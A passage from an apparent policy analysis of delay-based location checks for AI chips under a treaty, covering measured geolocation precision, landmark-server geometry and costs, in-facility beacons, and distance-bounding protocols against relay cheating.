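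The IAPS memo adopts this method but draws its curve above about 95 percent of the observed points rather than all of them, so about 1 in 20 of the calibration measurements came from a machine farther away than the curve allows. This keeps a few unusual readings from inflating every circle, and an export agency looking for patterns across thousands of chips can tolerate the errors. A treaty verifier can't treat them as random, because a state that wanted to hide a chip would try to put it among the 5 percent by giving it an unusually direct connection. Even a curve drawn above every point can't rule this out, because it covers only the routes that someone measured. A private fiber running almost straight for 2,900 kilometers could return a reply in 30 milliseconds, and that distance is nearly twice the longest in Sheng and colleagues' data for that delay.

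A calibrated circle is therefore a kind of location estimate, even though it looks like a distance limit on a map. O'Gara and colleagues describe other methods that estimate a position without drawing a boundary. Some use past data to find the most probable position given the delays to all the landmarks, and others search for the point that best fits the delays.

Abdou and colleagues go further and don't use real distances at all. They count each millisecond as one kilometer and look only at proportions. Three servers form a large triangle, and the device forms a smaller triangle with each pair of them. The total area of these three triangles equals that of the large one if the device is inside it, and is greater if the device is outside. Their system allows some tolerance for network noise and accepts the device if it passes this test in enough rounds. This can work well in practice, but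 passing doesn't put any physical limit on where the device is.

An owner who delays replies on purpose can only enlarge a distance limit. But by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others, the owner can shift an estimate of the chip's most likely position toward a false location.

A treaty verifier can still use calibration as a source of warnings. Inspectors who have seen a chip in its rack can record how long its replies normally take from there. IAPS suggests that a sudden rise or fall from that baseline could mean someone has moved the chip. It could also mean the data center has changed its network connection, so the verifier would have to ask what happened.

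## What precision has been measured over the internet

Researchers have tested delay-based location checks on ordinary internet computers for more than a decade. In well-connected regions, when nobody was interfering with the timing, the checks located some of the machines to within 100 kilometers. Advocates often use that figure to sum up the results. Tests on AI chips are much newer, and few have a published figure for how closely they located the chips.

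### Triangles the size of Maryland

In *Location Verification on the Internet* (2014), Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot tested their triangle method, Client Presence Verification, on about 80 computers in the United States and Canada. The computers belonged to PlanetLab, a network that researchers used for internet experiments. The team formed 34 triangles, each with three of the computers as landmarks. For each triangle, all the other computers claimed to be inside it, which produced 146 true claims and 2,301 false ones.

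In the headline result, the method rejected 2 percent of true claims and accepted 1.1 percent of false ones, but these figures leave out honest machines close to a triangle's edge. With those machines included, it rejected 12.3 percent of true claims (about 18 machines) and accepted 9 percent of false ones (about 207 machines). False acceptances rose too, because the team had to loosen its thresholds to accept the honest machines near the edges.

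Even the worse pair of figures probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. The team knew where every machine was when it chose the best thresholds for each triangle, then calculated the error rates on the same machines. Each triangle had only about four honest machines on average, so it was easy to find thresholds that fit them. A treaty verifier would have to set its thresholds before it knew whether anyone was cheating.

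*Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (Abdou and van Oorschot, 2019) describes a method that checks whether a machine is inside a triangle, but not where in the triangle it is. The triangles ranged from about the size of Maryland to close to the size of Spain, equal in area to circles with radii of 100 and 400 kilometers. The method would work poorly for much smaller areas because its timestamps are precise only to a millisecond, and a signal travels 200 kilometers through fiber in that time.

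### The 100-kilometer results

In 2022, Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz published VerLoc, a system for checking the locations of machines in a decentralized network. In a memo, IAPS cites it as evidence of accuracy within a 100-kilometer radius in Europe, with 80 landmarks drawn from a network of 3,500 machines. Elsewhere in the memo, IAPS describes the result as a median error under 100 kilometers, which is a much weaker claim because up to half of the machines could have been off by more than that. Sheng and colleagues describe VerLoc's output as a most likely location with a confidence score, which is an estimate of where a machine is and not a limit on how far away it could be.

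IAPS adds that Sheng and colleagues achieved similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks, but their data are less encouraging than that suggests. They tried to confirm the positions of 450 machines from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of internet measurement devices. They first used 22 and then 37 public cloud servers as landmarks, nearly all of them in the United States, and later used 450 RIPE Atlas machines.

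| Landmarks | Honest machines confirmed to within 100 km | To within 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | About 20% | About 80% |
| 37 | About 25% | About 85% |
| 450 | About 45% | About 95% |

Even with 450 landmarks, the system confirmed fewer than half of the machines to within 100 kilometers. Using 20 times as many landmarks only slightly more than doubled the share. Sheng and colleagues think the improvement came largely from landmarks being on more internet providers' networks, which suggests connections between networks matter as well as distance to the nearest landmark.

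In another test, 206 machines in Canada, Mexico, Cuba and Puerto Rico reported false locations in the United States. Rejecting any machine that the measurements allowed to be more than 1,000 kilometers from its reported location caught all of them. But this rule also rejected some machines that reported their true locations: 5 percent with 450 landmarks, 15 percent with 37 and 20 percent with 22. Raising the limit to 1,500 kilometers cut these false rejections to 2 percent with 450 landmarks, but about a tenth of the false locations were accepted.

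That result is useful for export control, where an agency may be satisfied with catching most cheats, even if it also investigates a few honest owners. It is little help in detecting that a chip has moved 10 kilometers.

IAPS cites 2024 research by Shinyoung Cho and colleagues as a sign that a verifier could use fewer landmarks without losing accuracy. This would lower the cost but not improve the precision. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) says that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Sheng and colleagues used nearly that many in and around one country, so "good" accuracy here must be coarse. The article's example is checking whether a chip is still in the country it was exported to.

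### Rented GPUs in 2026

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (June 2026) reports the most informative published test on AI hardware. The test used rented cloud machines, including one with an Nvidia B200, a recent data-center GPU. RIPE Atlas machines around the world served as landmarks and timed their connections to the B200's host computer. The fastest round trip, from the nearest landmark, took 0.79 milliseconds, so at fiber speed the host was at most 79 kilometers from that landmark. Together, measurements from the 168 usable landmarks ruled out all 11 decoy sites.

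The paper reports a smaller headline figure, placing the B200 within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center. This seems to be the distance between the claimed site and the position that best fit the delays, which would make it a location estimate. The paper also treats the claimed site as the true one, although nobody outside the rental company appears to have confirmed the address. The 79-kilometer limit is more useful to a treaty verifier, but it rises to about 118 kilometers if the signal could have traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum.

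The same paper shows how much the result depends on the landmarks and the timing method. For a machine with an older Nvidia V100, the smallest circle had a radius of 298 kilometers, because the nearest reliable landmark was farther away. In an earlier run with a different kind of timing message, only 30 of 48 landmarks gave a result, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometers. The machine was supposed to be in Sofia, but the measurements couldn't exclude Reykjavik.

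The GPU did not sign a reply to a timed challenge in any of these runs. For the B200, the landmarks timed a connection to an open port on the host, which the host's network software can answer without involving the GPU. A separate test identified the GPU from small differences in its memory timing. The timing therefore measures the distance to the computer at that network address, and a signed reply from the GPU would have taken longer. The paper describes the location result as accurate to somewhere between metropolitan and continental scale, and unable to identify a rack.

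### What is known about the H100 demonstration

Supporters of chip tracking often cite the H100 demonstration that used Google's cloud for its landmarks. Transformer doesn't say who carried it out, where the chips were or how precisely the measurements located them. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, also says that working prototypes exist on H100s but doesn't name who built them.

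Because the demonstration gives no distance, it is evidence that an H100 can take part in a timed check, but not of the check's precision. Google's cloud was convenient and cheap, but may not have been the best choice for precision. IAPS recommends landmarks that connect directly to the chip owner's internet provider, because large private networks like Google's can add delay.

CAIS Action Fund says that timing can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 kilometers), but it cites no measurement. The B200 test came very close to that precision, but Sheng and colleagues' results suggest that tests of most machines would not, at least when the landmarks are spread across a whole country.

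### What Nvidia has disclosed

Nvidia has said even less about the precision of its own software. An Nvidia official compared it with other internet-based services, according to *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, a copy of the Reuters report. That comparison reveals little, since the results above range from 79 to more than 3,000 kilometers. To judge the software, a treaty negotiator would need to know its typical and worst errors in kilometers, how often it places a correctly declared chip in the wrong country, and where Nvidia's servers are. The negotiator would also need to know whether the GPU signs the timed reply itself or the host computer answers for it.

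Nvidia is probably in the best position to supply figures on how accurately chips in real data centers can be located. It could compare its software's location estimates with addresses its staff have confirmed on visits to customers. If it published the spread of errors, without naming any customer, outsiders would learn more about this accuracy than they have from all the academic tests so far.

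Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project that will test the company's system on 16 H100s in a government-funded research institute. The institute will plan the attacks without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails. One target is to detect whether the GPUs have been moved without authorization, but Lucid doesn't say how far they would have to move. Lucid also warns that the system is not good enough for a treaty.

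### Why the figures don't compare

Several of the published figures are close to 100 kilometers, but they measure different things, so they don't confirm each other.

| Test | What the landmarks timed | Figure | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdou and colleagues, US and Canada | Research computers | 100 to 400 km | Radius of a circle with the same area as the triangle |
| VerLoc, Europe, as cited by IAPS | Machines in a decentralized network | Under 100 km | Median error of a location estimate |
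| Sheng and colleagues, US | Internet measurement devices | 100 km | Greatest possible error for the best 45% of honest machines |
| *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, B200 | The GPU's host computer | 79 km | Distance limit from the nearest landmark, for one machine |

Abdou and colleagues noted in 2014 that some methods for locating internet devices already had median errors of a few kilometers. This is good enough for choosing which advertisement to show someone, where a wrong guess does little harm. But a treaty verifier cares most about the worst errors, which can be large even when the median is very low.

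The tests also involved little or no deliberate cheating. In the experiments by Abdou and colleagues and by Sheng and colleagues, most of the "cheats" were ordinary machines that had false claimed locations but answered as fast as they could over their usual connections. A state with its own fiber and network engineers could do much more to deceive such a test.

How the results would carry over to a data center is less clear. An office or home connection can add delays that a data center avoids, so Sheng and colleagues may have understated the precision possible with chips, as the B200 host's fast reply suggests. But a chip's signed reply has to pass through a firewall, the building's network and the host computer, which most of the tests left out. Abdou and van Oorschot report that when researchers added simulated wifi delays to the readings from honest machines, false rejections doubled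 from 2 to 4 percent. Data centers don't connect GPUs by wifi, but busy host computers could have a similar effect.

Nearly all the results come from North America and Europe, which have dense networks and many places to put landmarks. IAPS warns that providers in less developed regions may send domestic traffic through another country. It also expects China's Great Firewall and network structure to cause longer delays and unexpected routes. IAPS considers this a minor problem for an anti-smuggling check, which only has to confirm that chips remain in permitted countries. But in a treaty between the United States and China, many of the declared facilities would be in China, so the verifier would need good precision there too.

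### How many alarms honest chips would cause

Suppose a treaty covers 100,000 chips, all in their declared facilities, and 5 percent of honest readings exceed the verifier's calibrated limit. Taking one reading per chip would produce 5,000 false alarms per round. Running a round every six hours, to leave little time for moving chips, would produce 20,000 a day, more than any inspectorate could check in person.

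A false alarm rate of 5 percent is realistic, since Sheng and colleagues' system rejected that share of honest machines with 450 landmarks and a limit of 1,000 kilometers. Treaty limits would need to be far tighter. At 100 kilometers, the same system would have rejected about 55 percent of honest machines, which would mean 55,000 false alarms per round if 100,000 honest machines were checked.

Combining several landmarks can increase the share of honest chips that are wrongly flagged. If each of ten landmarks has an independent 5 percent chance of producing a circle that wrongly excludes the declared site, about 40 percent of honest chips will have at least one such circle. The verifier can ignore a few outlying circles, as Sheng and colleagues do to guard against dishonest landmarks, but the chip could then be anywhere in a larger area.

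The usual solution, which IAPS also proposes, is to repeat the check. If the errors in each round were independent, an honest chip would have a 0.0125 percent chance of failing three times in a row (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). About 12 or 13 out of 100,000 honest chips would fail all three rounds, few enough for inspectors to manage easily.

But the errors are unlikely to be independent. All the chips in a building usually send their replies through the same few network connections. If one of those connections takes an indirect route, every chip behind it may fail, both in that round and in the next. Suppose the 100,000 chips are spread equally over 20 buildings, and each building has a 5 percent chance of a bad connection. The average is still 5,000 alarms per round, but about a third of the time there are none, and otherwise there are at least 5,000. If the bad connection lasts for weeks, three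 rounds barely reduce the number of alarms.

The experiments give some evidence that errors persist when measurements are repeated. Sheng and colleagues attribute the large errors that remained with 450 landmarks to machines with poor connections to neighboring providers, which would still be there in the next round of measurements. In Abdou and van Oorschot's results, increasing the number of repeated measurements from 10 to 100 cut false rejections from 4.1 to 2.0 percent, but increasing it to 600 made no further difference. Repetition seems to quickly filter out brief delays but not lasting ones.

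Waiting between rounds makes the errors somewhat more independent, but it gives a cheating state more time. With rounds six hours apart, a chip removed just after one round wouldn't fail a third check until about 18 hours later. By then, 16,000 missing H100s could have finished a training run that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans. Repeating the check every few minutes would avoid this, but the readings would mostly be affected by the same congestion.

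One advantage of shared connections is that the verifier can compare chips with their neighbors, which would produce fewer false alarms than testing each chip against a fixed limit. If 5,000 chips in a building all slow down by the same amount, inspectors have one network problem to investigate, and the host may be able to explain it with a maintenance record. Something has probably changed for a group of 16 chips if only those 16 slow down. This comparison wouldn't expose a state that moved all of a building's chips together, and it wouldn't detect a very short move. Moving a rack 100 meters away adds about a microsecond to the round trip in fiber, which ordinary variation on the internet would easily hide.

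### Which treaty claims the results support

The evidence is strongest for showing that a chip is not in a particular country, provided that country is far away. With a limit of 1,000 kilometers, Sheng and colleagues' system caught every false location claim in their test, and the B200 measurements excluded all the decoy sites. The results also support claims that a chip is in a particular country if the declared facility is well inside a large country with good networks. None of the published methods comes close to distinguishing a chip in southern Johor, Malaysia, from one just across the strait in Singapore.

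The round trip between the B200 and its nearest landmark was 0.79 milliseconds, about 80 times as long as the roughly 10 microseconds needed to identify a particular campus the size of Abilene's. It corresponds to a circle with a radius of 79 kilometers, which covers nearly 20,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Slovenia. Identifying a hall would require a round trip 100 times shorter than identifying the campus does.

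To show that a chip has not left since the last check, checks must be frequent enough to catch a trip and precise enough to detect the distance moved. Frequency is the easier requirement. In Abdou and colleagues' experiments, 10 to 20 repeated measurements took only one or two minutes, so a verifier could check often enough to catch most trips that go far enough to detect. But at the precision of these experiments, a check would probably still pass if a state moved chips tens of kilometers from the declared facility.

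## Placing landmark servers near the facility

The precision of a location check depends much more on the distance to the nearest landmark than on the number of landmarks. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports a far tighter distance limit for the B200 than for the V100, although the two machines had almost the same number of landmarks. Those tests had to rely on existing landmarks, but a treaty verifier can negotiate to put servers beside the declared facilities.

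### How resolution depends on landmark distance

If a landmark is L kilometers from a chip at its declared facility, the distance limit can't be less than L, or it would exclude the chip's true position. A landmark 50 kilometers away can't give a circle with a radius under 50 kilometers, however good the connection. The actual radius is L multiplied by the path stretch, so with a path stretch of 1.5, this landmark gives a radius of 75 kilometers.

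This circle is centered on the landmark, so if the landmark is west of the facility, the circle extends only 25 kilometers east of the facility but 125 kilometers west of it. A landmark is therefore most useful for ruling out places on the opposite side of the facility. If the verifier is worried about a particular building east of the facility, the landmark should go to the west.

A second landmark at the same distance to the east removes most of the excess, because the chip must now be within 1.5L of both landmarks. Along the line between the landmarks, the two circles overlap from 0.5L west of the facility to 0.5L east of it, a length of L. At right angles to that line, a point y kilometers from the facility is √(L² + y²) from each landmark. Setting this equal to 1.5L gives y = L√(1.5² − 1), or about 1.12L, so the overlap is about 2.2L wide. The overlap is 50 kilometers by 112 when L is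 50 kilometers, and 1 kilometer by 2.2 when L is 1 kilometer.

Another pair of landmarks, to the north and south, cuts off the two ends of this region and leaves a rounded square about L across. Its corners are on the diagonals. A point on a diagonal, p kilometers from the facility, is √(L² + p² + √2 × L × p) from each of the two farther landmarks. Setting this distance equal to 1.5L shows that the corners are p ≈ 0.62L from the facility.

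The same calculation works for any number of evenly spaced landmarks:

| Landmarks around the facility | Farthest the chip could be from the facility | When L is 50 km | When L is 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5L | 125 km | 2.5 km |
| 2 | 1.12L | 56 km | 1.1 km |
| 3 | 0.72L | 36 km | 0.72 km |
| 4 | 0.62L | 31 km | 0.62 km |
| 8 | 0.53L | 26 km | 0.53 km |
| Unlimited | 0.5L | 25 km | 0.5 km |

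*The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper supporting the bill by the location-technology company GeoComply and the advocacy group American Security Fund, says that adding landmark servers shrinks the area where a chip could be. This is true at first, but going from four landmarks to eight reduces the farthest the chip could be from the facility by only about 15 percent, and even a complete ring of landmarks would leave a circle with a radius of 0.5L. Moving the original four landmarks to half their distance from the facility would halve every distance.

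With four landmarks, confirming that a chip is within 1 kilometer of the center of a campus like Abilene's requires an L of about 1.6 kilometers or less, which puts the landmarks just outside the fence. Confirming that a chip is within 100 meters, as needed in Ashburn, would require landmarks within about 160 meters. For a single hall, they would have to be about 16 meters away, which usually means inside the building.

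These figures are for a chip in the middle of the site. A chip near the fence is harder to confirm because it is farther from the landmark on the opposite side. If L is 1.6 kilometers and the chip is 800 meters east of the center, the western landmark is 2.4 kilometers from the chip. From that landmark, the verifier can only confirm that the chip is within 3.6 kilometers, a range that extends a kilometer beyond the eastern fence. The verifier could bring the landmarks closer or accept that the chip might be in a strip of land outside the fence, which is reasonable if the strip is a field.

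Knowing the address also reduces the number of servers needed. If a verifier didn't know where the chips were, it would have to cover the whole country, and placing a landmark within 1 kilometer of every chip would take about 2,500 times as many servers as placing one within 50 kilometers. With declared facilities, four servers per site are enough at either distance.

### Straight fiber and real routes

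The path stretch of 1.5 is the best case if the verifier assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Even in a perfectly straight fiber, a signal covers 200 kilometers per millisecond, while the verifier has to allow for 300. Any detour multiplies the stretch. The Moscow to New York route that IAPS describes is about 1.47 times the straight-line distance, so its path stretch would be at least 2.2. For the Tokyo chip timed from Osaka, the path stretch at vacuum speed is about 3.5. With four landmarks at that stretch, the chip could be 2.7L away instead of 0.62L.

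Detours can be proportionally much worse over short distances. Suppose a landmark is 1 kilometer from the facility but uses a different internet provider, and the two providers exchange traffic in a city 50 kilometers away. Each message between the landmark and the facility travels about 100 kilometers, which gives a distance limit of about 150 kilometers. Placing the landmark at the exchange instead would tighten the limit to about 75 kilometers.

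A landmark therefore has to be close to the facility on the network as well as geographically. IPinfo, a company that locates internet addresses, describes the same problem in *The Infrastructure Behind Active Measurement*. It says one server in a poorly covered network improves its accuracy more than a dozen in Amazon's cloud regions. At the least, a treaty landmark should connect to the facility's own internet provider.

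A direct fiber from the landmark to the facility would avoid the exchange and most of the routers. In simulations by Rajaraman and colleagues, each router added about 65 microseconds to the round trip, equivalent to nearly 10 kilometers at the speed of light in a vacuum. Even one such router would add too much error for a campus check. Good data-center switches are much faster, often taking a microsecond or less, but the simplest solution is a cable with no equipment between its ends.

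The host could reduce the path stretch further with hollow-core fiber or a line-of-sight radio link. If the stretch fell to 1.1, four landmarks would limit the chip to within 0.14L of the facility. Landmarks 5 kilometers away would then limit the chip's location about as tightly as landmarks 1.1 kilometers away on ordinary fiber. This could suit a large rural campus where the verifier can't get land near the fence.

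The verifier could measure the length of an ordinary cable and subtract the known delay, but inspectors would have to guard or seal the whole route so that the host couldn't swap the cable for something faster.

### Response time limits what nearby landmarks can do

Each microsecond of uncertainty in the chip's response time adds 100 meters to the distance limit at fiber speed and 150 meters at vacuum speed. Moving the landmark closer does nothing to reduce this. For straight fiber and the vacuum rule, the limit in kilometers is:

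D = 1.5L + 0.15u

Here u is the part of the response time, in microseconds, that the verifier can't safely subtract. The next table applies this to four landmarks and shows the farthest the chip could be from the facility.

| Uncertain response time | Landmarks 50 km away | 10 km away | 1 km away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 km | 6.2 km | 0.62 km |
| 1 microsecond | 31 km | 6.3 km | 0.78 km |
| 10 microseconds | 32 km | 7.8 km | 2.2 km |
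| 100 microseconds | 47 km | 22 km | 16 km |
| 1 millisecond | 187 km | 158 km | 151 km |

Moving the landmarks from 50 kilometers to 1 kilometer away makes the region where the chips could be about 40 times narrower if the timing uncertainty is 1 microsecond, but hardly helps if it is 1 millisecond. The verifier should therefore find out how fast and how consistently the chips can reply before paying for servers next to the facility.

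In simulations by Rajaraman and colleagues, allowing for slow honest replies left a wide timing margin, even though the chip was only 300 meters from its 5G base station and the verifier's server was beside the network equipment that served it. They set the time limit to accept 99.9 percent of honest replies, which made it 2.60 milliseconds longer than the fastest honest reply took. They estimate that this gap could hide 260 kilometers of fiber, but warn that the estimate is not a security guarantee. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the same gap would correspond to 390 kilometers.

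Most of that delay came from how a 5G network schedules messages. The estimate ranged from 165 to 973 kilometers depending on the length of the network's time slots, and a feature missing from the simulator would remove a handshake that took 2.27 milliseconds. A cable doesn't have this scheduling problem, so 5G seems a poor choice for checking a building, despite the advantage of having a radio in the same package as the chip.

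The same system works well for checking which country a chip is in. In the simulations, the verifier could be up to 1,410 kilometers from an honest chip and still distinguish it from one 3,000 kilometers away whose replies traveled at vacuum speed. The formula above gives a similar distance limit of about 2,970 kilometers for an L of 1,410 kilometers and a time limit of 5.72 milliseconds at the base station. An export agency could use that level of precision, but it is about 3,000 times too coarse to confirm that a chip is on a particular campus.

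### How fast current hardware replies

Published timings for current hardware are far too slow for signal-delay checks, mainly because they measure longer procedures. A *confidential compute attestation guide* from io.net, which rents out GPUs, tells users to expect its verification script to take 30 to 45 seconds, or up to a minute on the first run, when it has to download reference files.

Using a security module in the host computer would not easily solve the problem. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a proposal for catching cheats in Linux games, timed a security module built into an Intel platform as it produced a signed report on the computer's state. This took 2.10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11 seconds. In 0.11 seconds, light in a vacuum could travel 16,500 kilometers and back. A module in a server might be faster, but its timing would have to be about 100,000 times more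 consistent to reduce the variation to a microsecond.

A treaty verifier needs to know how quickly a GPU can sign a fresh random number and send it back, which neither of these timings covers. Nvidia could measure this on its own chips in an afternoon. The measurement should include the fastest reply an expert could get from the hardware.

Some of the delay in the host computer is probably avoidable. Rajaraman and colleagues cite measurements of a program that forwards messages inside a 5G network. With ordinary software, the typical delay was 77 microseconds, but 1 percent of messages took 517 microseconds or more. With DPDK, a toolkit that lets a program bypass the operating system and use the network card directly, these figures fell to 8.2 and 16.2 microseconds. At vacuum speed, this reduces the difference between a typical message and a slow one from the equivalent of 66 kilometers to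 1.2 kilometers. Forwarding a message is easier than getting a GPU to sign one, so these results are encouraging only for the network part of the delay.

The follow-up memo from IAPS recommends keeping only the fastest of many replies, which would remove much of the remaining variation but not the minimum time that every reply takes. If that minimum is 50 microseconds and the verifier can't rule out that the host could shorten it, the distance limit grows by 7.5 kilometers, however many times the verifier repeats the check.

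Another approach is to subtract one landmark's round-trip time from another's. The host takes roughly the same time to respond to each landmark, so the subtraction cancels out that time. Satellite receivers use a similar method to deal with errors in their own clocks. But it works only if the host is honest, because a host can produce any differences by delaying its replies to each landmark by a different amount.

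Adding hardware next to the chip may be more dependable. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure and handles the location check. They estimate that it would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips, which would be faster than creating new accelerators. Because the processor would have few other tasks, its response time could also vary much less than a busy server's. The processor would have to be impossible to separate from the accelerator; otherwise, the check would locate only the processor.

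### Choosing the servers and their connections

Rented cloud servers are the quickest option. They can rule out distant countries, but the verifier can put them only where a cloud company has a data center. The nearest large group of cloud data centers to the Abilene campus is around Dallas, about 275 kilometers away. One server there would give a radius of at least 410 kilometers under the vacuum rule, even with perfectly straight fiber. The verifier would also have to trust the cloud company about the server's exact location.

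In Ashburn, by contrast, a verifier could rent space within a few hundred meters of almost any declared facility, but the check also has to be most precise there. An isolated campus needs purpose-built landmarks, but the region can be much larger. If the nearest building that could house a cluster is 10 kilometers away, four landmarks could be up to 16 kilometers from the campus, provided the fiber was straight and the response time was known exactly. An uncertainty of 67 microseconds in the response time would use up the entire 10-kilometer margin, however close the landmarks were.

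Treaty negotiators have another reason to prefer isolated campuses when they choose sites for consolidation, because building a few small server huts in open country is far easier than cutting 50 microseconds from the response time of every chip in Ashburn.

A treaty should specify dedicated landmarks on direct fiber for the main check. Rented servers on the public internet could be a cheap backup to detect whether chips have been moved a long way when a direct link is down. Connecting the two kinds of landmark to the facility by separate routes would also help inspectors tell a broken cable from a missing chip.

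Four dedicated landmarks are probably too few in practice because one will sometimes fail. If the southern landmark went offline, only the eastern and western circles would limit how far north the chip could be, and its greatest possible distance from the facility would rise from 0.62L to 1.12L. With six evenly spaced landmarks, that distance would start at 0.55L and rise to only 0.72L after one failure. Where a coast or a neighbor's land makes even spacing impossible, the verifier should prioritize landmarks on the opposite side of the facility from the places where the host could most easily hide chips.

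### Can dense landmarks check a single data center?

In its 2024 proposal, IAPS suggested that placing many landmarks close to areas of interest would allow more precise location checks, "perhaps even at the data center level". It envisioned several scattered locations within each city, and cited research in which well-placed landmarks brought the median error below 10 kilometers. It also warned that a hostile state could more easily capture landmarks near its chips.

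Landmarks spread around a city might typically be 10 kilometers from a facility. According to the table above, four of them on perfectly straight fiber would confirm a chip's location to within about 6 kilometers if the response time were known exactly, 22 kilometers if it were uncertain by 100 microseconds, and 158 kilometers if it were uncertain by a millisecond. Around Ashburn, even the smallest of these distances would include dozens of other data centers. City-wide landmarks could confirm that a chip is at an isolated campus with no other suitable building within 10 kilometers, but only if the uncertainty were below about 23 microseconds.

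The suggestion is more plausible if "dense" means that a server is about a kilometer away, with a direct fiber to the building and a response time known to within a few microseconds. Inspectors could then check whether chips are on a particular campus, but not whether they are in a particular building with close neighbors. This system would be very different from the IAPS proposal, which uses ordinary servers, the public internet and a software update to the chips.

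### What the landmarks would cost

Published cost estimates are for export control and vary widely. In its 2024 proposal, IAPS estimated that "several dozen" landmarks at most would be enough worldwide. It very tentatively put the cost of each server at $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those rates, fifty servers would cost between $375,000 and $1.1 million over three years. IAPS's later estimate in Transformer was 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, which is up to ten times as many servers at 4 to 12 times the yearly cost per server.

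Avellar and Grunewald reconcile the totals by treating the original figure of under $1 million as the cost of developing firmware and counting the servers separately. In the 2024 proposal, however, that figure was meant to cover the whole scheme. The higher price per server seems more realistic for a network that has to operate in many countries. IPinfo, which aims to have 2,000 measurement sites, says that servers are the smallest part of its costs and that the main investment is in procurement, contracts and relationships with suppliers.

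With four landmarks per site, a treaty with 50 declared sites would need 200 servers. If each server were a mile (1.6 kilometers) from the center of its campus, the geometry would allow a resolution of about 1 kilometer. IAPS estimates that leasing dark fiber (installed but unused cable) costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. The estimate was meant to show what an evader might pay, but a verifier could lease the same kind of cable.

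| Yearly expense | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 200 at $25,000 each | $5 million |
| Direct fiber | 200 one-mile links at $1,200 to $18,000 each | $0.24 million to $3.6 million |
| Total | | $5.2 million to $8.6 million |

Using six landmarks per site would raise the total to between $7.9 million and $12.9 million a year, about the same as the top of IAPS's range for a worldwide network.

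Rural campuses may have no spare cable running in the right directions, so the builders might have to dig new trenches. At an assumed $100,000 per mile, 200 links would cost $20 million. A secure hut with its own power supply and alarms might cost $100,000 per server, adding another $20 million. Inspectors would also have to visit the huts, and their salaries could easily exceed the cost of the equipment.

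All this is still cheap compared with the chips. If each of the 50 sites held 10,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, the chips would be worth more than $15 billion. The $40 million for trenches and huts would be less than 0.3 percent of that. Treaty parties could afford to double or triple the number of landmarks, but the extra servers would add almost nothing if reply times were uncertain by even 100 microseconds. They would get more for their money by paying chipmakers to measure and reduce the response time.

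## Installing beacons inside the facility

Landmark servers outside a facility can't compensate for chips that reply at unpredictable speeds. A treaty could let inspectors install facility beacons, which are trusted timing or radio devices placed inside a declared facility and secured so that nobody can move or alter them unnoticed. The internet then no longer adds delay to the measurement. The chip's response time still matters, but inspectors can measure it far more precisely from the same building.

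### The timing budget

Light in a vacuum travels one kilometer in 3.3 microseconds. To prove that a chip is within 500 meters, a beacon must therefore receive the chip's reply within 3.3 microseconds of sending the challenge. That limit includes the time the chip takes to answer.

The building's own equipment uses up most of the 3.3 microseconds allowed. If 200 meters of fiber connect the beacon to the rack, the round trip takes 2 microseconds. A fast switch might add half a microsecond in each direction. That leaves 0.3 microseconds for the network card, the host computer and the GPU, which is too short for any current server to sign a reply. A GPU takes roughly that long just to read one value from its own main memory.

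A coarser test can tolerate much larger timing errors. Suppose the nearest place where the host could secretly run the chips is 5 kilometers away. To pass the check from there, the host would need a relay to forward the challenge from the declared facility to the chip and return the reply. The detour would add at least 33 microseconds at the speed of light in a vacuum, or 50 in fiber. Inspectors who had already timed the chip in its rack could notice this added delay even if the chip normally took hundreds of microseconds to reply.

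| Distance to the hidden chip | Added delay at vacuum speed | Added delay in fiber |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.67 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 500 m | 3.3 microseconds | 5 microseconds |
| 1 km | 6.7 microseconds | 10 microseconds |
| 5 km | 33 microseconds | 50 microseconds |
| 50 km | 333 microseconds | 500 microseconds |

For this coarser test, the response time has to be consistent but doesn't have to be short. If the slowest reply the verifier will accept takes over 33 microseconds longer than the fastest the hardware can produce, the host can relay the challenge to a chip 5 kilometers away and still reply in time. The host could also intercept the challenge at the beacon's port, which in the example above would save 3 microseconds of cable and switch delay.

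Good software could probably meet this requirement, since slow messages took only 8 microseconds longer than typical ones with the forwarding program that bypassed the operating system. That difference would be fine for an isolated campus but far too large in Ashburn, where a relay to the building next door might add less than a microsecond.

### Separating the cryptography from the timing

Producing a digital signature takes longer than the few microseconds allowed. Distance-bounding protocols avoid this problem by doing the slow cryptography before or after a very fast timed exchange. They defend against relay attacks, which also threaten contactless payment cards and wireless car keys, according to *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026).

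*Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Brands and Chaum, 1994) described the first distance-bounding protocol, intended for cash machines. If a beacon and a chip used it, each would first generate a list of random bits. The beacon sends its first bit, and the chip immediately replies with its own first bit. The beacon times this exchange and repeats it for the rest of the list. Afterwards, the chip signs both lists.

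A relay could try to save time by collecting the chip's bits in advance, but it would have to guess the beacon's bits, and the final signature would expose any wrong guess. With 64 bits, its chance of guessing them all is about 1 in 18 quintillion. Brands and Chaum also describe a version for a chip that might itself try to answer before the challenge arrives. The chip commits to a secret list of bits beforehand, then combines each challenge bit with the next secret bit, so it can't work out the right answer until it receives the challenge.

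*An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* (Hancke and Kuhn, 2005) puts all the cryptography before the timed part. The two devices share a secret key and exchange numbers that they will never reuse. Each then uses the key and these numbers to calculate the same two lists of bits. In the timed part, the chip answers a challenge of 0 with the next bit from the first list and a challenge of 1 with the next bit from the second. Each time, it permanently deletes the corresponding bit from the other list.

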